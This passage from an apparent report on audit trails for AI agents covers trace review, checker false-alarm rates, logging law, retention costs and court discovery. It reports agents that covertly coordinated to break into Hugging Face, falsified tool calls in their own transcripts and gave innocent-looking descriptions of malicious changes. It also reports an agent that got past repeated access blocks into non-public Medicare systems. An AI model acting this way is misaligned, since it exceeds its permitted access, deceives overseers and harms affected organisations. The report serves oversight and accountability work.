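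One group of participants saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. The other two groups saw no prediction: the second saw the same evidence as the first, and the third saw the evidence on all three price levels. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two and relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, though it was slightly more likely to go against correct ones.

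Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The score for each estimate was:

(estimated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if it turns out right and 0.64 if wrong, while 50% always scores 0.25. Participants in the evaluative group could press one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. Their decisions were not significantly better, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence.

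The studies' designs may explain their different results. Kornowicz used 20 facts about each person, while Le and colleagues used six about each house. Participants in the earlier study also saw some evidence without asking for it. People who rarely open sources may not press buttons for evidence either, so the hospital group should probably put the case for D in the report itself rather than behind a link. Both studies used members of the public and simple statistical models, so neither shows how a purchasing manager would use an agent's report.

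### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often fail to help. Fok and Weld argue that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

In their example, an AI system claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without further information, a person has to trust the system or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the route takes much less time than finding it, so the person can benefit from the system even if it makes more mistakes than they do.

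Most explanations don't make an AI system's answer easier to check. A system that judges film reviews might highlight the words that influenced it most, but a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the verdict is right, because how convincing the highlighted words look is not a reliable sign.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks and ask when a person with an AI system did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks in which the explanation made verification possible. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three tasks people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made verification possible, and they developed their theory about verification to fit these results.

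Their argument also gives a reason to report excluded options. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. Drawing the route to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest route to each exit. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, but the same reasoning applies to the pumps. A manager who sees only A's costs can check the addition, but needs the costs of B, C and D as well to find out that A isn't the cheapest.

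For a single decision, they care more about whether someone can check an explanation than whether it is faithful. By that standard, a cost comparison is useful even if cost wasn't the agent's real reason for choosing A.

A failed check also doesn't establish the correct answer. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, and a wrong price for A doesn't show which supplier the group should choose.

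### Reading traces at scale

An organization that runs an agent 10,000 times a month can't check every trace by hand, so developers have tried using language models to read them.

Automated methods did poorly in two 2025 tests of finding errors in agent records. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the errors that people had marked in 148 long traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

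Finding the step that caused an error is often harder than finding the agent that caused it, because an error may become visible long after it occurs. In the pump run, the agent drops D at step 31, but the problem began at step 17, when the certificate page failed to load. A model that reads only the end of the trace could identify the wrong step as the cause, and the group might then change the rule on certificates instead of telling the agent to retry failed pages.

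Newer models may do much better on both tests, and newer tools help by reorganising the trace first. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system in which one agent condenses each trace into a standard format, a second looks for problems and their causes, and a third writes a report covering several runs. The system's quality still depends on the underlying model, especially in specialised fields, and it assumes a moderate number of runs. Condensing a trace can also remove important details, as can happen when an agent condenses its own notes.

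### What a 5% false alarm rate means

Even a good automated checker can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs are faulty, and the checker flags 80% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones, it will flag 80 faulty runs and 495 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

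Only 80 of the 575 flagged runs, or about 14%, are faulty. At 20 minutes per run, investigating all 575 takes one person about 192 hours. After the first few dozen false alarms, that person may well start to dismiss flagged runs too quickly.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching extra faults. If the checker flagged only 1% of sound runs, it would raise 99 false alarms instead of 495, and 45% of its warnings would be right. If it instead caught every faulty run but still flagged 5% of sound runs, only 17% of its warnings would be right.

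The group could also run a second checker on the 575 flagged runs. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 89 runs for people to review, of which 64 would be faulty. That would reduce the human work to about 30 hours, but the two checkers together would miss 36 faulty runs instead of 20. Real checkers often make the same mistakes, so the second one would probably remove fewer false alarms than that.

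Someone should also read a random sample of the runs that the checker didn't flag, to learn what the checker misses. The sample needs to be large. With 20 faulty runs among 9,425, a sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including at least one. The group would need to read around 1,300 for a 95% chance.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers could learn from the records in six days at OpenAI.

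The records included more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and visible reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if every transcript were only that long, reading all of them would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

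| Question | What the researchers established | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack; roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether a few agents based on other models also took part |
| In what order did things happen? | The main sequence of events | Some exact times, and why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July |
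| Why did they do it? | The agents' messages and reasoning point mainly to a wish to learn how the test scored them | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances |
| Did they alter the records? | At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all of them apparently small trials | Whether subtler changes had escaped notice |
| Did they try to deceive people? | A few agents gave harmless-looking descriptions of malicious changes | Whether stronger examples exist |

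The falsified tool calls matter for any audit trail. If an agent can interfere with the logging software, the log may be no more reliable than the agent's own account.

#### How complete were the transcripts?

At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much the transcripts covered, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI later traced six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

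OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. METR concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that conclusion, because 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as about 94.6%. The transcripts also had gaps, and METR estimates that they contain a little over 90% of the activity.

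An organization can use the same test on its own records. The hospital group could take 100 orders at random from its purchasing system and try to find the agent run behind each. This would miss runs that never led to an order, just as the researchers' sample couldn't reveal agents that communicated only through other channels.

#### Missing times and unreliable analysts

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to reconstruct those times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and estimate the times of the actions in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are where known times are sparse.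 A timestamp on every action would have made most of this work unnecessary.

Because nobody could read all the material, the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. These agents wrote over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, so they could make bad behaviour seem more innocent than it was.

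GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers. They spot-checked its work, but this was difficult because the messages made little sense out of context. According to METR, a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors but couldn't have covered the same material in six days. The analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

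METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers couldn't run the main model themselves. METR accepted no payment. It states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But it acknowledges that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders influenced some of its decisions about the text.

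The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such questions too, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### When nobody is looking

Having detailed transcripts of the attack didn't ensure that anyone read them at the time. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week, well after the threat was under control.

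Another OpenAI agent caused an incident while doing ordinary research, in this case on public spending on medicines. The *Services Australia* page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says that on 18 June 2026 the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials said that it had accessed non-public files and written files to an internal server. No one is known to have found that it accessed personal Medicare information, but such access could have gone undetected if the records are incomplete.

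A reviewer could have read the agent's finished research without suspecting any of this. The evidence would be in the trace and the server's logs. A simple automated search could flag runs in which a site refused access several times and then granted it. A person would still have to check them, because some would be harmless, for example if the agent had the right password and entered it on the third attempt.

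OpenAI notified the Australian government, but the database's summary gives no date for the discovery of the incident or for the notice. An organization needs both dates, as well as the date of the incident, to work out how long it took to discover the incident, which shows how well its monitoring works, and how long it then took to tell the people affected.

Long delays can also destroy evidence. If a server's operator kept its logs for only 60 days, the entries for 18 June would disappear on 17 August. An operator that learned of the incident after that would have to rely on the agent's owner for an account of what the agent had done.

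## What do laws and supervisors require to be recorded?

Some laws require organizations to keep records for a minimum period, but the main AI rules don't require the hospital group to keep a list of the suppliers its agent dropped. The laws that require reasons for a rejection are older ones on credit and public purchasing, and they apply whether or not an agent did the work.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

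The record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or judging a person's creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. An agent that compares pump suppliers fits neither description, although software inside the pumps might fit the second.

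Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider (roughly, the vendor) and the deployer need to monitor it.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by face in camera footage. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The minimum does not include inputs that matched nobody.

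For other uses, people can disagree about which events must be recorded. Suppose a bank's agent assesses a loan applicant and can't open the web page that would confirm her employer. A careful reading of Article 12 would include that failure, since it could lead to a wrongful refusal. A vendor might still think it enough to record the time, the model version and the decision.

Article 13 requires instructions for deployers that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Like a model card, these instructions describe the system rather than any particular output.

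Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires of them.

The Act requires the provider's technical documentation to explain the key design choices, including the assumptions behind them. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation wouldn't include an assumption that the agent makes during a run, such as a three-year service life.

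None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline.

The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because technical standards were delayed. Two of these standards concern logs. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, went out for comment as a draft international standard in 2025. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

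A company that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only after the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Drafts and international standards that Europe hasn't adopted don't give this presumption. A vendor's claim to follow ISO/IEC 24970 is therefore useful mainly as a reason to ask which version the vendor means and which events it logs.

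### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for an explanation when a decision based on an AI system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III systems. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which a bank could hardly do without some record of the run.

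The date from which people can use this right is less clear. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the logging duties, but it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which the amendment also postponed.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a similar right, whether or not the system is high-risk. Someone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it.

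The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement. Telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

This amounts to a sensitivity analysis for one person. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with €200 more income a month. The company can find that figure with one calculation if it uses a conventional scoring formula, but with a language model it would need to rerun the decision with different incomes.

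The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A deployer that rents its system therefore can't assume that the vendor's secrecy justifies withholding the information from the customer.

The GDPR covers sources fairly well, since people can also ask a company for any available information about where it got their data. The regulation doesn't require the phone operator to say which other contracts it considered offering.

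### US bank guidance without agents

On 17 April 2026 three US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that expected banks to document their models' key assumptions. The three were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

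The guidance also leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. If a bank calculates a credit score, has an agent read the applicant's bank statements, and then applies a fixed limit on loan size, the guidance covers only the score, although any of the three steps could determine the outcome.

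The guidance sets no enforceable standard, even for the score, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

In the meantime, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination by mid-2026, without requiring specific practices, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). A Reuters report of 13 October, published by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), says all three supervisors were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can clearly track and audit agents' decisions. They also asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority,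 whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down.

Reuters attributed the questions about tracking and auditing to two unnamed people, and all three supervisors declined to comment. Its sources said supervisors were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. A bank could therefore have to answer questions about its audit trail without official guidance on what a good answer would contain.

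### The OCC framework of November 2026

The OCC went further on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework also covers ordinary chatbots and agents, because a recent executive order adopted "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for AI.

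Examiners may still refer to the OCC's framework when they review national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The most serious outcome for a bank would be a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that it has to correct. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026). Examiners therefore cannot issue one just because a bank departed from the framework.

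One of the framework's 16 components is "Documentation & Auditability". The OCC groups this with testing, vendor risk and internal audit as evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. An article in the National Law Review describes the practical aim as keeping "records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions".

A second article there, National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, is more specific and advises banks to preserve the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes needed to reconstruct important outputs and actions. This is the article's advice, not the OCC's wording. The list covers sources but not assumptions or excluded options. A bank that followed it could show that its agent recommended a loan at 7%, which documents the agent read and who approved the loan, but might be unable to say whether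 the agent had considered a smaller loan.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that data governance, another component of the framework, may include lineage (where data came from and what happened to it along the way) and how long the bank keeps the data. Data governance may also cover data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs.

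The framework is clearest about what an agent may do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state an agent's limits in terms that someone can test. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if a bank approves an agent for internal research and the agent emails a borrower an accurate interest rate, nobody could spot the problem from the email alone. The bank has to compare the log of the agent's actions with the record of what it was allowed to do, as Crowell & Moring suggest.

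Examiners may also sort each use of AI into four tiers. An agent that makes payments on its own is in the top tier, and a tool that answers employees' general questions is in the bottom tier. Summaries of internal documents for credit memos are in the third tier if a person must review them. That placement depends on the reviewer being able to catch mistakes, which is difficult if the summary leaves out an assumption about the borrower's income.

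One factor in the sorting is "provenance", which here means the system's origin, such as whether the bank built it or relies on a third party, not the source of a particular fact. Another is explainability, which, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), includes whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as explaining a refusal of credit. Those duties are binding, unlike the framework.

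If an agent goes wrong, the framework suggests that the bank may identify everyone affected and assess the harm to each. To do this, the bank needs records it can search across runs, because even a complete record of one customer's case won't show that 400 others were charged the same wrong fee.

The OCC says in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The footnote doesn't identify the AI system or the passages it helped with, so it is of limited use as a decision record.

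### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required US lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. A lender normally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't reach the required score isn't enough.

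The official commentary on the rule describes how to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who passed or only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 60 | 35 |
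| Time in current job | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Savings | 40 | 35 | None |
| Total | 140 | 205 | |

The lender would give debt relative to income as the first reason and time in the current job as the second. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

An agent that reads bank statements and writes "refuse: unstable income" has no such table. The reason looks specific enough, but the commentary requires reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the agent refused because of the applicant's debts, the notice would be wrong, and the applicant might spend a year fixing the wrong problem. A lender could test the reason by rerunning the agent, but it would be simpler to let the agent extract the figures and leave the decision to a formula whose points anyone can inspect.

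Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, the other recorded information they used to evaluate them, and the statements of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. For most business credit, the period is 12 months. The consumer period is more than four times as long as the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs. The duty to keep the information used in the evaluation is close to a duty to keep the agent's sources.

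The rule has no separate item for assumptions. It is strict about excluded options in one respect, because each rejected applicant is entitled to reasons. But it doesn't require the lender to explain why it never considered offering a smaller loan.

### Canada and the securities regulators

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has taken a different approach from its US counterparts. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk explicitly covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It binds federally regulated financial institutions as supervisory guidance, not as a statute.

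OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models and to document each model's data, limitations and assumptions in proportion to its risk. This gives Canadian banks a basis for documenting an agent, which the US guidance of April 2026 does not provide. But the documentation covers the model, so it doesn't have to include what an agent assumed about an individual borrower.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published a supervisory toolkit on AI in 2026. IOSCO can't impose duties on firms directly, so a broker's or fund manager's record-keeping duties come from its national regulator.

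### Where the law asks about rejected options

The closest legal match to the hospital group's problem is the EU's 2014 public procurement directive, which is not about AI. If the group were a public body in the EU, the directive would normally cover a purchase of this size. The group would have to write a report that names the rejected candidates and bidders, gives the reasons for rejecting them, and explains why it chose the winning bid. It would have to keep the documents for at least three years after awarding the contract.

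An agent's failure to open D's certificate page would be a poor reason to give in such a report, and D could challenge it. The directive covers only companies that applied or bid, so the report wouldn't list a tenth supplier that never heard of the tender. A private hospital group would have no such duty under the directive, and would have to write the requirement into its own purchasing policy if it wanted such reports.

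| Rule | Who must comply | Sources | Assumptions | Excluded options | Records kept for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Database searched, for remote biometric identification | Design assumptions only, in separate documentation | Absent | At least 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | Only if a main element of the decision | Only if a main element of the decision | Absent | No period in the article | Depends on the high-risk classification |
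| GDPR, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Organizations making fully automated decisions about people | Required on request, if available | Principles actually applied | Absent, but the Court suggests explaining what would change the result | No fixed period | Already applies |
| US guidance, April 2026 | Nobody; agents are out of scope | Absent for agents | Absent for agents | Absent for agents | No period for agents | April 2026 |
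| OCC framework | Nobody; it guides examiners | Suggested, through data lineage | Not required | Not required | No binding period | November 2026 |
| US Regulation B | Lenders | Required: recorded information used in the evaluation | No separate requirement | Required for refused applicants; absent for other loans | 25 months for consumer credit | Already applies |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Canadian federally regulated financial institutions | Expected for the model's data | Expected for the model | Absent for individual outputs | No fixed period for outputs | May 2027 |
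| EU procurement directive | Public buyers, above a set contract value | No separate requirement | No separate requirement | Required for rejected candidates and bidders | At least 3 years | Already applies |

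## What does keeping records cost, and who holds them?

Few of these rules specify how detailed an agent's records should be, so the hospital group mostly has to decide for itself. Storage is cheap enough to keep nearly everything, but reviewers' limited time, privacy law and the risk of lawsuits are reasons to keep less. Some records may also stay with the vendor.

### Storage, engineering and people

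*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measured traces averaging 4.6 MB per request, with the largest at 27.46 MB. Recording them slowed requests by only 0.1%.

The amount of storage needed depends heavily on the framework, the software used to build the agent. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested eight frameworks on the same questions about a set of documents. LangGraph kept 5.10 MB per task and SmolAgents kept nothing. CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK each kept about a third of a megabyte, but only OpenAI's records were complete enough to reconstruct what the model had read at each step. Storing repeated passages only once shrank the records by a factor of 5 to 33 without making them less complete.

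If an agent saves its whole history again at each of n steps, storage grows roughly with n(n + 1)/2, so a run twice as long needs about four times the space. In one test, an agent that read a 2 KB file 200 times stored 323 MB. In a real system for supply-chain quotes, the median task's records took up 715 KB, but one task's took up 131 MB.

The table estimates the costs for an organization with 10,000 runs a month, using measured trace sizes but assumed prices, wages and working times.

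| Item | Basis | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of average traces | 4.6 MB per run; $0.025 per GB per month | $41 a month by the end |
| The same, if every trace were very large | 131 MB per run | $1,180 a month by the end |
| Building a gateway and linking the records | Two engineers for three months at $100 an hour | $96,000 once |
| A person checking every run | 20 minutes each at $60 an hour | $200,000 a month |
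| A person checking 5% of runs | Same | $10,000 a month |

A searchable database costs more than plain storage, but people's time would still dominate.

The engineering is hard to avoid because the logs that come with agent frameworks aren't independent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks and found that in all of them, only the software running the agent wrote the record. In 19 of 28 runs, the record from one framework, SWE-agent, omitted tool calls that the model had made. The researchers also made another framework write 28 false records, and all of them passed its hash-chain verification.

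In one test, automatically comparing an agent's record with a second one kept outside the agent's software caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Giving a language model the second record along with the first barely improved its answers, so an organization should budget for comparison software as well as a second logger.

### Personal data in a trace

A full trace copies whatever the agent reads. If the hospital group lets its agent search the repair records, the agent might find a technician's note naming the patient who was attached to a faulty pump. The trace would then include the patient's name, although nobody needs it to compare suppliers.

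The GDPR allows an organization to use only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose (data minimization) and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also have their data erased in some circumstances, for example when the organization no longer needs it. These rules conflict with keeping full traces, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which step an auditor will ask about.

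Despite the right to erasure, an organization can keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. It can't keep data just because it might be useful one day, so it should write down why it keeps traces and when it will delete them.

A name can be hard to erase because the trace may contain many copies of it. *The Hidden Footprint* found that passages from the source documents appeared about eight times on average in LangGraph's records. A search for a patient's name also won't find places where the agent has called her "the woman in bed 12".

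It is better to remove names before the agent reads the text. If the group removes them only from the log, the log no longer matches what the model read, and a reviewer can't tell whether a name affected the result.

### Is it enough to keep hashes?

A common proposal for saving space is to delete the text and keep only its hash. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes a way to audit systems that try a cheap model first and pass harder requests to a stronger one. Its records store hashes instead of text and take up about 1.5 KB per request. That is roughly 1/3,000 the size of the average trace above, though the two systems do different work.

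But a hash can only confirm a text that someone still has. If A has deleted its price page, the group can't recover the contents from the hash. If A produces a page with a different hash, the group knows that something differs but not what. The price might have changed, or only the date at the top of the page.

A hash doesn't hide short pieces of data well, because anyone can guess the data and check each guess against the hash. If patient numbers have seven digits, there are only 10 million possibilities. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try them all in 10 seconds and find the number behind any hash. The hash then works as a code for the patient, and it may still count as personal data under the GDPR.

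Adding a long secret random value to each number before hashing it prevents such guessing. The group can later delete the secret value, but then it can't use the hash to confirm a patient number either.

A better compromise is to store the text separately, with its own deletion date, and put its hash in the audit trail. The chain still verifies after the group deletes the text. For A's price page, the group could delete the full copy after a year but keep the few lines with the price and its conditions, since these contain no personal data.

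### Records in court

US courts generally treat AI prompts, outputs and logs like emails, according to the law firm Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). An organization's legal duty to preserve evidence covers any that are relevant, and the organization may have to give them to its opponent in a lawsuit. This probably includes logs on a vendor's servers if the organization can log in and export them.

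A lawsuit can also affect how long a vendor keeps data, even for users who aren't party to it. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a judge in that case ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Katten notes that the order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or privacy laws required it. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days.

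According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still holds some data from April to September that year.

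The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, lecturer Ryan Kriger responds that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data.

A zero-retention agreement would have kept the hospital group's data out of this dispute. But the vendor would then have no copy to give the group, so the group would have to save its own.

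#### Are conversations with an AI system privileged?

US law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for a lawsuit (work product). In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither protection covered about 31 documents recording an executive's conversations with Claude. The executive, accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to prepare his defence after learning that he was under investigation.

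Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others. The executive had also used Claude without instructions from his lawyers. Rakoff left open whether the privilege might have applied if lawyers had told the executive to use Claude.

Other courts have been more protective. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided one week earlier, in which a judge refused to let a company investigate how its opponent, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT. The judge regarded AI programs as "tools, not persons". Duane Morris' *What Happens In AI Tools Doesn't Stay In AI Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Texas court mostly protected a party's ChatGPT conversations but required some disclosure. Duane Morris represented one of the parties in that case.

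None of this would help the hospital group much. Katten expects no protection for ordinary business use by people who aren't lawyers and aren't preparing for a lawsuit, and comparing pump suppliers is that kind of use.

#### Too many records, or too few?

Some companies would rather keep fewer records because an opponent in a lawsuit could use them against the company. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer reports that lawyers have already quoted companies' AI chats in court as evidence of what the companies knew and intended.

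Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a case that followed a fatal explosion in Houston. An engineer hired by the manufacturer 3M as an expert witness had to produce about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history during questioning, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. The chats probably hurt 3M's case, though the verdict doesn't make clear how much.

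Missing records caused trouble in an environmental group's lawsuit against Shell. The group's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o to decide which documents to review, but nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. In November 2026 a judge upheld an order to disclose them because they were part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

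Mondaq's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* points out that prompts like these can reveal an analysis's assumptions and the criteria for selecting documents. Shell can now suggest that the prompts filtered out documents that favoured it. Even if that isn't true, the environmental group will find it hard to disprove without the full set.

The hospital group would be in a similar position if supplier D complained about its exclusion. A full trace would show that the certificate page failed to load, which is embarrassing, but also that nobody excluded D deliberately. Without the trace, the group could say very little about why D was excluded.

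The group can't wait until it is sued to decide which records to keep. A deletion schedule that applies to every run is easier to defend than deletions made after a complaint, but the group must suspend the schedule for relevant records once it has a duty to preserve them. It also can't rely on only the helpful parts of its records in court. In two cases Katten describes, parties used AI outputs in their court filings and lost protection for the related prompts.

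### What a vendor doesn't share

A deployer that buys an agent can record only what the product makes available. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they were at the end of 2025. It is based on public information and correspondence with developers, and no tests were run.

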